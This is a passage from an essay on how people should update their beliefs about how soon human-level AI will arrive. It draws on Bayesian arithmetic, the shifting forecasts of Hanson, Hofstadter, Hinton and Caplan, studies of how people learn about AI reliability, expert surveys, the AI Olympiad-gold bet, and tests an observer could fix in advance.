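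Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters who follow Bayes' rule exactly but start out unsure how long changes in interest rates tend to last. If their initial beliefs are centred on too little persistence, they make the same errors as real forecasters. The errors are reversed if those beliefs are centred on too much persistence, and disappear if they are centred on the truth. Quarterly changes give little information about the long run, so the simulated forecasters learn slowly and are still far from the truth after 70 years.

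Their mistaken starting point could be reasonable. In 1951 the United States had been on a gold or silver standard for almost all of its peacetime history, and interest rates had been stable. A sensible forecaster would have thought the huge, lasting rise and fall that followed unlikely.

A person who watched AI research go through several booms and disappointments could likewise have expected each burst of progress since 2012 to fade. She would have been repeatedly surprised in the same direction, yet each update could have been correct given what she believed at the time. The average in Carlsmith's rule is over the futures she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She can't predict her errors without knowing which of those futures will happen.

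This defence covers mistakes that are obvious only in hindsight. It doesn't help the guest if she already expects, before the evening, that the evening will double her credence. Once she notices that she has been surprised in the same direction five times, she also has evidence that her picture of the trend is wrong, though not that the next surprise will go the same way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that its forecasters had promised to update in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that in 2025 experts' forecasts of AGI moved later, before moving earlier again.

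### Loyalty to old numbers

*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a blog post from October 2023, tries to put Carlsmith's advice into practice. It lists developments to expect by the end of 2024 and how much each should change the author's mind. For example, the author expects AI agents acting on the internet to be worrying when they arrive, and is "trying to price that in now". The post also warns that writing the list might make it harder to respond properly when events turn out differently.

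Carlsmith has a similar concern about his own rule. Suppose the guest had always said 1%, and after the evening she thinks 30% is right. By the 1/x limit, she should have given herself at most a 1 in 30 chance of ever reaching 30%. He advises her not to settle on 5% for the sake of looking consistent, because the 1% may have been wrong, and in that case she should say "oops" and adopt the better number. He thinks people fail to do this more out of embarrassment and group loyalty than out of respect for probability theory, and he asks others not to make fun of those who change their minds.

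Many stated probabilities were never carefully considered. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. He says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40. His stated probability has grown by a factor of ten billion, although he received no evidence, because he made up both numbers.

The guest should still re-examine her old number, since it may reflect evidence that she has lost sight of in her excitement. She can ask what her credence should have been before the evening, given everything she knew then. Suppose she had been saying 5% but decides on reflection that 30% would have been right. With the likelihood ratio of 2 from the original example, the demonstration then raises her credence to 46%. Of the total rise of 41 points, 25 correct an old mistake and 16 come from the demonstration. If she tells a friend that the evening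 took her from 5% to 46%, he will think the demonstration was much stronger evidence than it was. If his own credence was already a well-considered 30%, it should rise by only 16 points.

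## How people have changed their minds after seeing AI systems

In 1983 Robin Hanson was a 25-year-old graduate student in physics when he read about dramatic new demonstrations of AI. They surprised him, and he concluded that AI "must be getting near where it can exceed humans at most thinking". He left graduate school, moved to Silicon Valley and did AI research for nine years. Hanson now writes, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, that he was "quite wrong".

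He says he later realised that demonstrations like these had appeared in every decade since 1950. They were common even when human-level AI was far off, so his surprise in 1983 was not the strong evidence he had taken it to be.

He has since moved almost to the opposite extreme. His median date for human-level AI is about 2150, and he is "pretty sure" it won't arrive in the next thirty years. He gave these figures when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were the demonstrations in the news.

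The history he cites doesn't support so much confidence by itself. Suppose each of the six decades from the 1950s to the 2000s had one wave of striking demonstrations, and human-level AI followed none of them within ten years. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a one in eight chance that it will arrive within ten years of the next wave. This estimate also treats all the waves as alike, although nobody in 1983 could spend an evening discussing their profession with a machine.

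Hanson's other reason is that employers pay far more for people than for machines, and far more for machines in general than for AI. He thinks the time to worry about AI displacing people will be when AI's share of these payments is high, and so far it has been low and has risen very slowly. This share is a sensible measure of how much work AI does, but it may give little warning. A share of 0.1% would take 65 years to reach half if it grew by 10% a year, but only nine years if it doubled every year.

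### ELIZA, Hofstadter and Hinton

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the chatbot ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He was also alarmed that some psychiatrists thought such a program could develop into an automatic form of therapy.

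The story of the secretary is weaker evidence than people often suggest that a machine can easily fool someone, because a person may want privacy while writing in a diary without believing that the diary understands her. The psychiatrists are better evidence of a mistake about AI, because they predicted what such programs would be able to do.

Douglas Hofstadter had decided after Deep Blue that chess didn't require thought, and at first he was equally unimpressed by language models. In a June 2022 Economist article, he described asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. It answered October 2016. He saw a "mind-boggling hollowness" in such answers. About a year later, he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity.

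What moved him was partly the speed of progress and partly how the new models worked. He had long believed that thinking depends on loops, in which a mind's activity feeds back into itself. In a language model, signals pass through the network in one direction only, and he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of that. He could have concluded, as he did about chess, that the behaviour needed less thought than he had supposed. This time he mostly changed his mind about the machines. (His premise is open to doubt, because the model reads each word it has written before it produces the next, which is a loop of a kind.)

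Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. That month his estimate was 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

Hinton cited two observations. A Google language model called PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had regarded as a sign of real understanding. The largest models also knew far more facts than any person, although they had perhaps a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion. From the second observation, he inferred that their way of learning might be better than the brain's. Because that argument is about how the system works, it could give him evidence about later models that a good conversation could not. But it considers only how much a model knows and leaves out how much text the model needs to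 learn it, which is vastly more than a person needs.

These cases are a biased sample. Reporters interviewed Hinton and Hofstadter because they were famous and had changed their minds, but had little reason to interview a professor who tried GPT-4 and kept his old forecast. If only 1% of 10,000 AI researchers had reversed their views in 2023, that would still have been 100 people, enough for many news stories.

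The AI researcher Alex Irpan is a less dramatic case, but a more useful one because he had written his forecast down. In 2020 he gave a 10% chance that AI would match people at almost all economically valuable work by 2035, and a 50% chance by 2045. In 2024 he raised the 2035 figure to 25% and left the 2045 figure unchanged. He had thought that making GPT-3 act on a user's intentions would be much harder than it sounds, but a little extra training on examples of instructions was enough, and could make a small model better at this than one a hundred times its size. He had also described a route to early AGI in which a popular app pays for its own improvement. He judged it unlikely at the time, but later wrote that "everything I thought was unlikely came true."

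So he moved 15 percentage points of probability from the decade after 2035 to the years before it. He explained that AGI will come fairly soon if making models bigger continues to work, and will take a while if it doesn't. But he had also become more confident that it would continue to work, which should have raised his figure for 2045 too. Suppose his confidence had risen from 30% to 50%, and he thought AGI by 2045 was 80% likely if making models bigger continued to work and 37% likely if it didn't. His chance of AGI by 2045 should then have risen from 50% to about 58%. Unless he had also come to think AGI by 2045 was less likely if making models bigger stopped working, he updated too little.

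### Hard successes and stupid mistakes

Experiments give a fairer picture of how people react, but the participants only predict whether an AI will get the next question right, which is a much narrower task than predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people assume that problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. The study took 414 problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by how many people got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, while the average person solved 67%. How hard people found a problem had no relation to whether ChatGPT solved it.

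In one experiment, 911 participants earned money for accurately predicting ChatGPT's answers, and 222 for predicting those of a randomly chosen person. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' confidence in the person fell by 6.5 points. Their confidence in ChatGPT fell by 3.2 points, though its actual success rate stayed the same. Participants also learned from its answers as if it were a person. Success on a hard problem raised their opinion of ChatGPT more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered it more than failure on a hard one.

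In a second experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

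The mistake had a fairly small effect. Over ten problems of each kind, people would get about 14.4 successes with the best policy and 13.2 by using the AI for everything. It matters more that so many people still made the mistake after 60 rounds of feedback. They seem to have concluded from the AI's success on hard problems that it must also be better at easy ones. The guest makes the same inference if she watches the system explain difficult mathematics and assumes it could run an office.

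The opposite error appeared in the third experiment, which used a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, but Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its real mistakes. Half the participants saw wrong answers that a person might have given, and the other half saw stranger ones that were equally useless. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install it is an understandable mistake, while an answer about baby food is a strange one. Participants who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their opinion of the chatbot much further, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of the others. Very few people in either group went on to use it, about 6 and 15 respectively by the published percentages, so the choice of link is the stronger result.

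People update too much on AI successes that would be hard for a human and on AI failures that would be stupid for a human. This could explain why one person is convinced that human-level AI is near by an AI's proof, while another is convinced that it is far off by ChatGPT's famous miscount of the letters in "strawberry". Each result is good evidence about the AI's ability at that kind of task, but weaker evidence about its other abilities than the same result would be for a human.

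In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's beliefs about how well it will do in other subjects. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles.

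For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about whether it could answer the other. For example, learning that a model could answer a question about a television comedy didn't change what they expected of its arithmetic. Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right ones. A program that the researchers trained to imitate the participants predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. This difference isn't necessarily a bias. If someone expects the model to succeed 80% of the time, she must change her belief four times as much after a failure as after a success for her expected change to be zero.

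The researchers then used this program to compare eight language models by how well their answers matched what people would expect. GPT-4 came first when wrongly trusting a model was treated as no worse than wrongly distrusting it. It came last when users needed to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, because its successes led people to trust it on questions it got wrong. But the scores at the 99% requirement were very close, at 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best of the small models. The comparison also relied on the program's predictions of what people would have done.

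*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) points to a broader form of the same error. People expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. This seems to conflict with the finding that one answer rarely changes beliefs about another subject. To explain part of the conflict, Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people treat mathematics and physics as closely related abilities, but not mathematics and literature. It probably also matters that one answer provides much less evidence than a series of them. An evening of good answers on a dozen subjects would give the guest an impression of the system as a whole, which she would then apply to subjects she never tried.

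### Beliefs that stay where they are

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's impression of an AI carries over from one task to another. In the study, 240 American adults worked with what looked like a single AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, for a total of 7,200 trials across the study. After every trial, they saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

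When a participant's belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their belief at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers count this as an error because they think a rational person would start afresh, but that standard is too strict. Real AI models that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others, so a user who has just seen the system fail at grammar has some reason to expect less of its travel plans. The participants couldn't know that the researchers had set the three accuracies separately.

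Within a task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Their beliefs also varied widely before the AI had answered anything, and each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with an initial belief about 8 points higher. Two people with different levels of trust could therefore see the same ten answers and still disagree at the end, because both updated too little.

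A few months later, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that hardly anyone moved half as far as Bayes' rule required. After 67.3% of trials, the participant's stated belief didn't change at all. When it did change, it moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required. The 95% figure overstates how well participants updated, because it excludes the trials where they should have changed their belief and didn't. But together the two figures suggest that people usually leave their beliefs unchanged and sometimes update them almost fully.

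The participants who never changed their beliefs in 30 trials had as much reason to do so as the others, because the AI's results differed from their expectations by just as much. Their final beliefs about the AI's accuracy were off by about 30 points on average, compared with 21 points for everyone else. Neither low AI literacy nor high self-confidence explained which participants never changed their beliefs.

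Some of those who reported no change may have changed their minds slightly and not bothered to move the slider, which the data can't distinguish from real stubbornness. Rounding like this is harmless if people remember the exact figure, but it can add up to a large error if they don't. Suppose the guest starts with a 30% credence that human-level AI is near, and each month brings independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The first month should take her to 32%. If she calls that "still about 30%" and starts from 30% again every month, she will still be at 30% after ten months, when she should be at 53%.

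People who spend an evening with an AI system are likely to update too much on one brilliant proof or one absurd blunder, and too little on the fifty ordinary answers in between. Someone who has ignored the ordinary answers for years may then find a brilliant one overwhelming, as Matthew Barnett did when he saw ChatGPT do things that GPT-3 could already do.

### What researchers forecast

AI researchers' forecasts have similarly stayed about the same for long periods and then changed suddenly. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed 296 machine learning researchers in 2019. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, compared with 2058 in a similar survey in 2016. Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 participants from the 2016 survey the same question again. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though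 with so few people this could be chance.

The researchers had noticed that AI was improving. In 2016 they expected an AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034, but their forecast for human-level AI didn't change. These forecasts are consistent if the researchers had decided that writing a bestseller needed less general intelligence than they used to think. Another possible explanation is that they revised only the forecasts that the new language models brought to mind.

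AI Impacts put the 2016 question to 738 researchers in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and to 2,778 in the autumn of 2023, after its release. The date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, after hardly changing in the previous six years. GPT-3 had already been available for two years at the time of the 2022 survey, so part of the shift may have been overdue.

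Such surveys are hard to use as evidence that people changed their minds, partly because the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Some researchers had to name the year by which human-level AI would be 50% likely, and others had to give its probability in a certain number of years. Zhang and colleagues found that the first version produced forecasts 57% shorter, so a forecast of 40 years in the second version would be about 17 in the first. Three years of progress in AI had made much less difference. The people answering also change from one survey to the next, so the average can move without anybody changing their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) therefore follows named forecasters.

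The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). In April and May 2026, it asked them when an AI system would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

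These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 is about 40%. The experts' answers imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, so they would put the chance that the milestone is near, in the sense used here, below 20%. But they might well think that human-level AI is near, because it requires much less than beating the top tenth of every profession.

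The panel answered before GPT-6 appeared and before this autumn's results in mathematics. Some of its short-term forecasts already looked too low. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of 3 hours and 24 minutes with 80% reliability. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

Nine months earlier, the institute had asked 264 of the experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. By the second survey, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. After the same nine months of AI progress, three quarters of them stayed within a point of their earlier rating, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

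### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to a summary on the Korean programmers' forum PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

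The percentages may make the disagreement look larger than it is, because they show how many people answered yes, not how confident each person was. Two people with credences of 45% and 55% would give opposite answers. If credences in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and people answered yes above 50%, the average credences would be about 77% for staff and 44% for the public, which is still a wide gap.

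In terms of the thought experiment's two inferences, the groups roughly agree about how able today's systems are and disagree mainly about how quickly developers will add what is missing. Another impressive evening with a current model would therefore do little to bring their views together, because it would mostly confirm what the public already believes.

Sacher and colleagues think staff and the public have had different experiences of AI. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong, so the groups don't seem to have different theories of the economy. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. Staff also see new models first and have watched one after another attempt the same work, which gives them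 evidence about the pace of progress that people who have seen only the latest model lack.

But people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and those who work there gain if it does. They also hear their colleagues' opinions every day, so their answers are far from independent. A single survey can't show how much of the gap each of these explains. To find out, researchers would need to survey people before they join and again a year or two later.

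The staff already look closer to the truth on the question about discoveries. Three months after the survey, Claude models helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and a discovery in medicine or physics usually needs experiments as well as reasoning, but few people would call this a lesser achievement. The result is weaker evidence about the staff's other forecast, since AI could make great discoveries by 2030 and still be unable to do 80% of the work of the people who built it.

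## Deciding in advance what would count as evidence

Before the evening starts, the guest can write down what she will ask, what would count as a good answer, and how far success or failure should move her credence. Judging the demonstration by these criteria gives better evidence than relying on her reaction afterwards, because she can't adjust them to suit the result.

If a tester asks 20 questions and decides only afterwards which answers matter, she can easily mislead herself. A weak system that answers brilliantly 10% of the time will probably give at least one brilliant answer, and judging it by that answer is like watching a demonstration in which the owner shows only the best of 20 trials. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by judging from the worst answer. Even a person who answers each question well 95% of the time will answer at least one badly in 64% of such tests. If either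 tester picks one question beforehand, the weak system has only a 10% chance of answering it brilliantly, and the capable person has only a 5% chance of answering it badly.

### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, argued in 2017 that no event short of human-level AI itself will make it common knowledge that human-level AI is near. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fire alarm makes it common knowledge that there may be a fire. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky pointed out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under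 a door, but people leave when it rings because they know nobody will think them foolish. He expected the signs that human-level AI is near to be more like smoke, in that someone could always explain them away.

He also doubted that experts would see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

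Yudkowsky thought that some leading researchers would accept that human-level AI was imminent only when an AI seemed smart in conversation, and that by then human-level AI would already exist. This was his own inference, and later events have counted against it. AI systems have talked sensibly for several years, yet they still fail at a great deal of ordinary paid work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky once attended a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then got 50 to 60% right, and the researcher was confident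 they would not reach 80 or 90% in two years. Within months, a new method had reached about 70%.

Yudkowsky concluded that people who can't say what will be impossible in two years shouldn't be sure about ten. This is a fair challenge to anyone whose confidence rests on a list of things AI can't do. It is a weaker challenge to Robin Hanson's argument from many small steps, which doesn't depend on any particular feat. Similarly, an insurer can predict quite accurately how many of 100,000 customers will die in the next two years, even if it can't name one who is certain to survive.

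Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's research institute, had answered an earlier version of the argument in 2014. In *Will AGI surprise the world?*, he predicted that policymakers and funders would respond as respected scientists began to say publicly that AGI might be only decades away, just as they had responded to global warming. They would generally know AGI was coming but would fail to coordinate well enough to make it safe. He still saw a "worryingly non-negligible chance" of AGI arriving without warning, because mathematicians sometimes prove a theorem suddenly after decades of failure. A commenter replied that such sudden breakthroughs are rarely useful straight away, since anything valuable would have attracted enough effort to arrive sooner and more gradually.

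The two views are compatible, because the people in charge can have plenty of warning without everyone agreeing that they have had it. Forecasts of when an AI would achieve a smaller feat, winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, give some support to both. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the median forecast was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. AI systems reached gold in July 2025, so the median forecast was 18 years too late when made four years before the event and nearly right a year before it.

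Yudkowsky has been right so far that people would not agree about human-level AI. OpenAI's president says it is here, while many experts expect AI that meets stricter definitions to be decades away. The guest therefore can't count on a public signal and needs her own criterion.

### Gates's biology exam

In mid-2022 Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to train an AI to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for university credit. The AI had to answer questions it had not been specifically trained on. Gates writes in *The Age of AI has Begun* that he chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as facts. He told OpenAI that success would be a true breakthrough, and he expected it to take two or three years. That September he watched OpenAI's model get 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right. It also did extremely well on the open-ended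 questions, according to GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance*. He concluded that AI was the most important advance since the graphical user interface.

Gates had said that passing the exam would be a breakthrough, and when OpenAI's model passed, he called it one. But he had not said what a pass would imply about human-level AI, so the exam could not settle that question for him. OpenAI also knew which exam to prepare for and ran the demonstration itself.

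Yudkowsky also warned in 2017 that AI's first impressive feats will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, as happened with chess. A criterion met years early may therefore have been easier than it looked. Even so, Gates learnt that his sense of the pace was wrong, because he had predicted how many years it would take.

### Caplan's midterms

The economist Bryan Caplan, initially a sceptic, reported in January 2023 that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He bet Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. The AI would have one attempt at each exam, Caplan would mark its answers as he would a student's, and Barnett could appeal to another economist. These terms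 made it hard for either of them to explain away the result.

OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave it the same exam and scored it 66. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan graded a separate attempt and gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had thought that a C was plausible for 2023, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me", he wrote. He didn't concede, because he still saw a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck.

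Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on his blog post about the exam, so he gave it the midterm for a new course, which had no earlier exams. GPT-4 got 74 points out of 90, the top score. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "This is the real deal," and compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who wouldn't believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

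The 95% base rate of failure was reasonable as his prior, as long as evidence could overturn it. A reader objected that someone who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time and miss every technology that matters, but that doesn't apply to someone who updates on evidence. If an A within three months was 30 times as likely for a technology that works as promised as for one that doesn't, that grade should have raised his credence from 5% to 61%.

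The exam showed less about reliability. One question asked whether a selfish person should become keener on education after learning that credit markets work badly. GPT-4 answered "true" when Barnett asked and "false" when Caplan did, yet got an A both times. Results also depend on the examiner. *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023) describes an exam set by another economist, who expected ChatGPT to get at least a few things right and was surprised by how badly it did. Some of the difference may come from the model version, since one reader reported that GPT-4 had solved a game theory problem that ChatGPT could not.

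Caplan changed his mind about what AI could do. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) grants that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffs at the idea that it will wipe out humanity. He and Barnett have made a second bet, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, on whether the world economy will exceed its previous peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043.

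That criterion is about AI's effects, which developers can't produce by training a model to pass a test. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets a nearer one. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, have staked $60,000 against $240,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. At those odds, the bet makes sense for them only if they think the chance is above 20%. A criterion like this can still be badly worded. The writer Freddie deBoer has bet that AI will not transform the economy by February 2029, and one of his conditions is that no official occupational category loses half its jobs. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, points out that deBoer could lose the bet because of one tiny sub-category. Human-level AI could also exist for some time before it showed up in growth figures, so the guest can't use them to judge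 the demonstration on the night.

### Gold at the Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about how smoothly AI would progress, so they looked for a prediction on which they differed. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, and gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem.

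If the two figures are 8% and 16%, a gold medal has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of Yudkowsky's view of progress. Someone evenly split between the two views starts at odds of 1 to 1, so a gold medal should move her to 2 to 1, or 67% for Yudkowsky's. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 84% to 92%, and her credence in his view would have fallen only to 48%, because both men thought gold unlikely.

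Christiano also wrote down how gold would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, which is another likelihood ratio of 2. Gold would also suggest that he had been too sure of his picture of the future.

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's answers. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows that the terms had been a little loose, because the two men had at different times mentioned the end of 2025 and the contest itself as the deadline. But Christiano confirmed that AI had reached gold. His other prediction held in 2025, since neither system solved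 the sixth and hardest problem.

The 67% is probably too high for a real observer. Christiano came to think it would be reasonable not to update much, because the bet tested a few hours of thought on each side more than it tested two theories of progress. One commenter suggested a ratio of about 1.05, which would take the observer from 50% to 51%. The result also doesn't make Yudkowsky's forecast good, since another commenter had said 30% and by the same arithmetic deserves almost twice as much credit.

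### When the feat comes by another route

In 2022 a jury member from a similar competition, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, warned Christiano that a medal might be weaker evidence than he thought. The five easier problems of 2015 would have suited specialised solvers, so a program combining such solvers might have scored 35 points that year without being close to able to solve the sixth.

The score in 2025 was also 35, with the sixth problem unsolved, but the method was different. Willison contrasts it with Google's silver medal in 2024, when people translated the problems by hand into a formal language for two specialised systems, which needed up to three days for some of them. In 2025 Google used a single model that finished within the students' time limit, and OpenAI described its system as a general-purpose language model.

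The medal was stronger evidence of broad ability than the jury member had feared because the systems took a general route, but the choice of problems weakened that evidence. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything AI had managed. A problem between these extremes would have been more informative. The progress was mainly in reliability, since the systems had one submission each and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

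A criterion that specifies only the feat combines these routes. Suppose a general system has a 20% chance of winning gold first if human-level AI is near and a 5% chance if it is not, while a specialised system has a 20% chance in either case. "An AI wins gold" then has a likelihood ratio of 40% to 25%, or 1.6. The ratio is 4 for "a general system wins gold first" and 1 for "a specialised system wins gold first", so a specialised system's win would not be evidence either way.

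An observer who waits until after the result to think about the routes to it can choose whichever ratio she likes, so she should list the routes beforehand, with a number for each. Christiano did some of this when he wrote that a gold medal won without solving the hardest problems would shift his view in the same direction, but by less.

She should also set the test conditions in advance. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the same exam becomes much easier if a team leader gives the students several days, rewrites the questions, submits only the best of six answers, or quietly withdraws when none is good. He declined to comment on any company's own results unless it had disclosed its method before the contest.

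People can interpret a result correctly and still predict wrongly what comes next. After the medals, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, since Olympiad problems take about an hour and a half each and research takes months or years. That was a sensible reading of what the Olympiad had tested, but sixteen months later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis working with Claude models.

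### What to do during the evening

If the guest rules out a trick by using the system on her own computer, then by the earlier numbers she is 49% confident that human-level AI is near. In the other two cases it is far off, and she gives 34% to the system having narrow ability and 17% to it having broad ability. More good conversation can't raise her confidence above 49%, so she needs tests whose results would tend to differ between the three cases. The chances of passing given below are invented.

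| Test | Pass if near | Pass if narrow | Pass if broad but far off | "Near" after a pass | "Near" after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh problems from her work | 85% | 60% | 90% | 54% | 32% |
| A task lasting days | 65% | 25% | 75% | 60% | 37% |
| Learning something and keeping it | 50% | 5% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| An expert in another field | 70% | 25% | 90% | 59% | 35% |

She can start with unpublished problems from her own work, as Caplan did with his new course. A system that relies on remembered answers should do worse on these than on textbook questions, and she knows the subject well enough to catch its mistakes. A pass changes her belief only a little, because a narrow system may be good at exactly her kind of work.

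Next she can give the system a job that takes a person several days, and change one of the requirements halfway through. To succeed, the system has to keep to a plan, notice when part of it no longer works, and fix its own errors. A good answer at dinner requires none of these. She should avoid software jobs because leading models can already finish some programming tasks that take a person a working week, so another success there would be likely in all three cases.

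Then she should teach it something new, such as a card game she has invented or her office's own procedure for handling complaints. She can correct its mistakes, then check a week later whether it remembers the lesson and improves with practice. This is the best of the four tests because it can distinguish "near" from a broad system that still can't learn a job. If the results are independent within each case, and the system passes the other three tests but fails this one, her credence in "near" ends at 46%, slightly below where it started. The three passes make narrow ability unlikely, but most of the credence it loses goes to the long road.

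She needs to decide beforehand whether the system may use notes. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC Prize's games when OpenAI's software carried its reasoning forward, so her choice could determine the result. One reason to allow notes is that employees keep them too. If she allows them, she should require more than recall, such as playing the tenth game better than the second.

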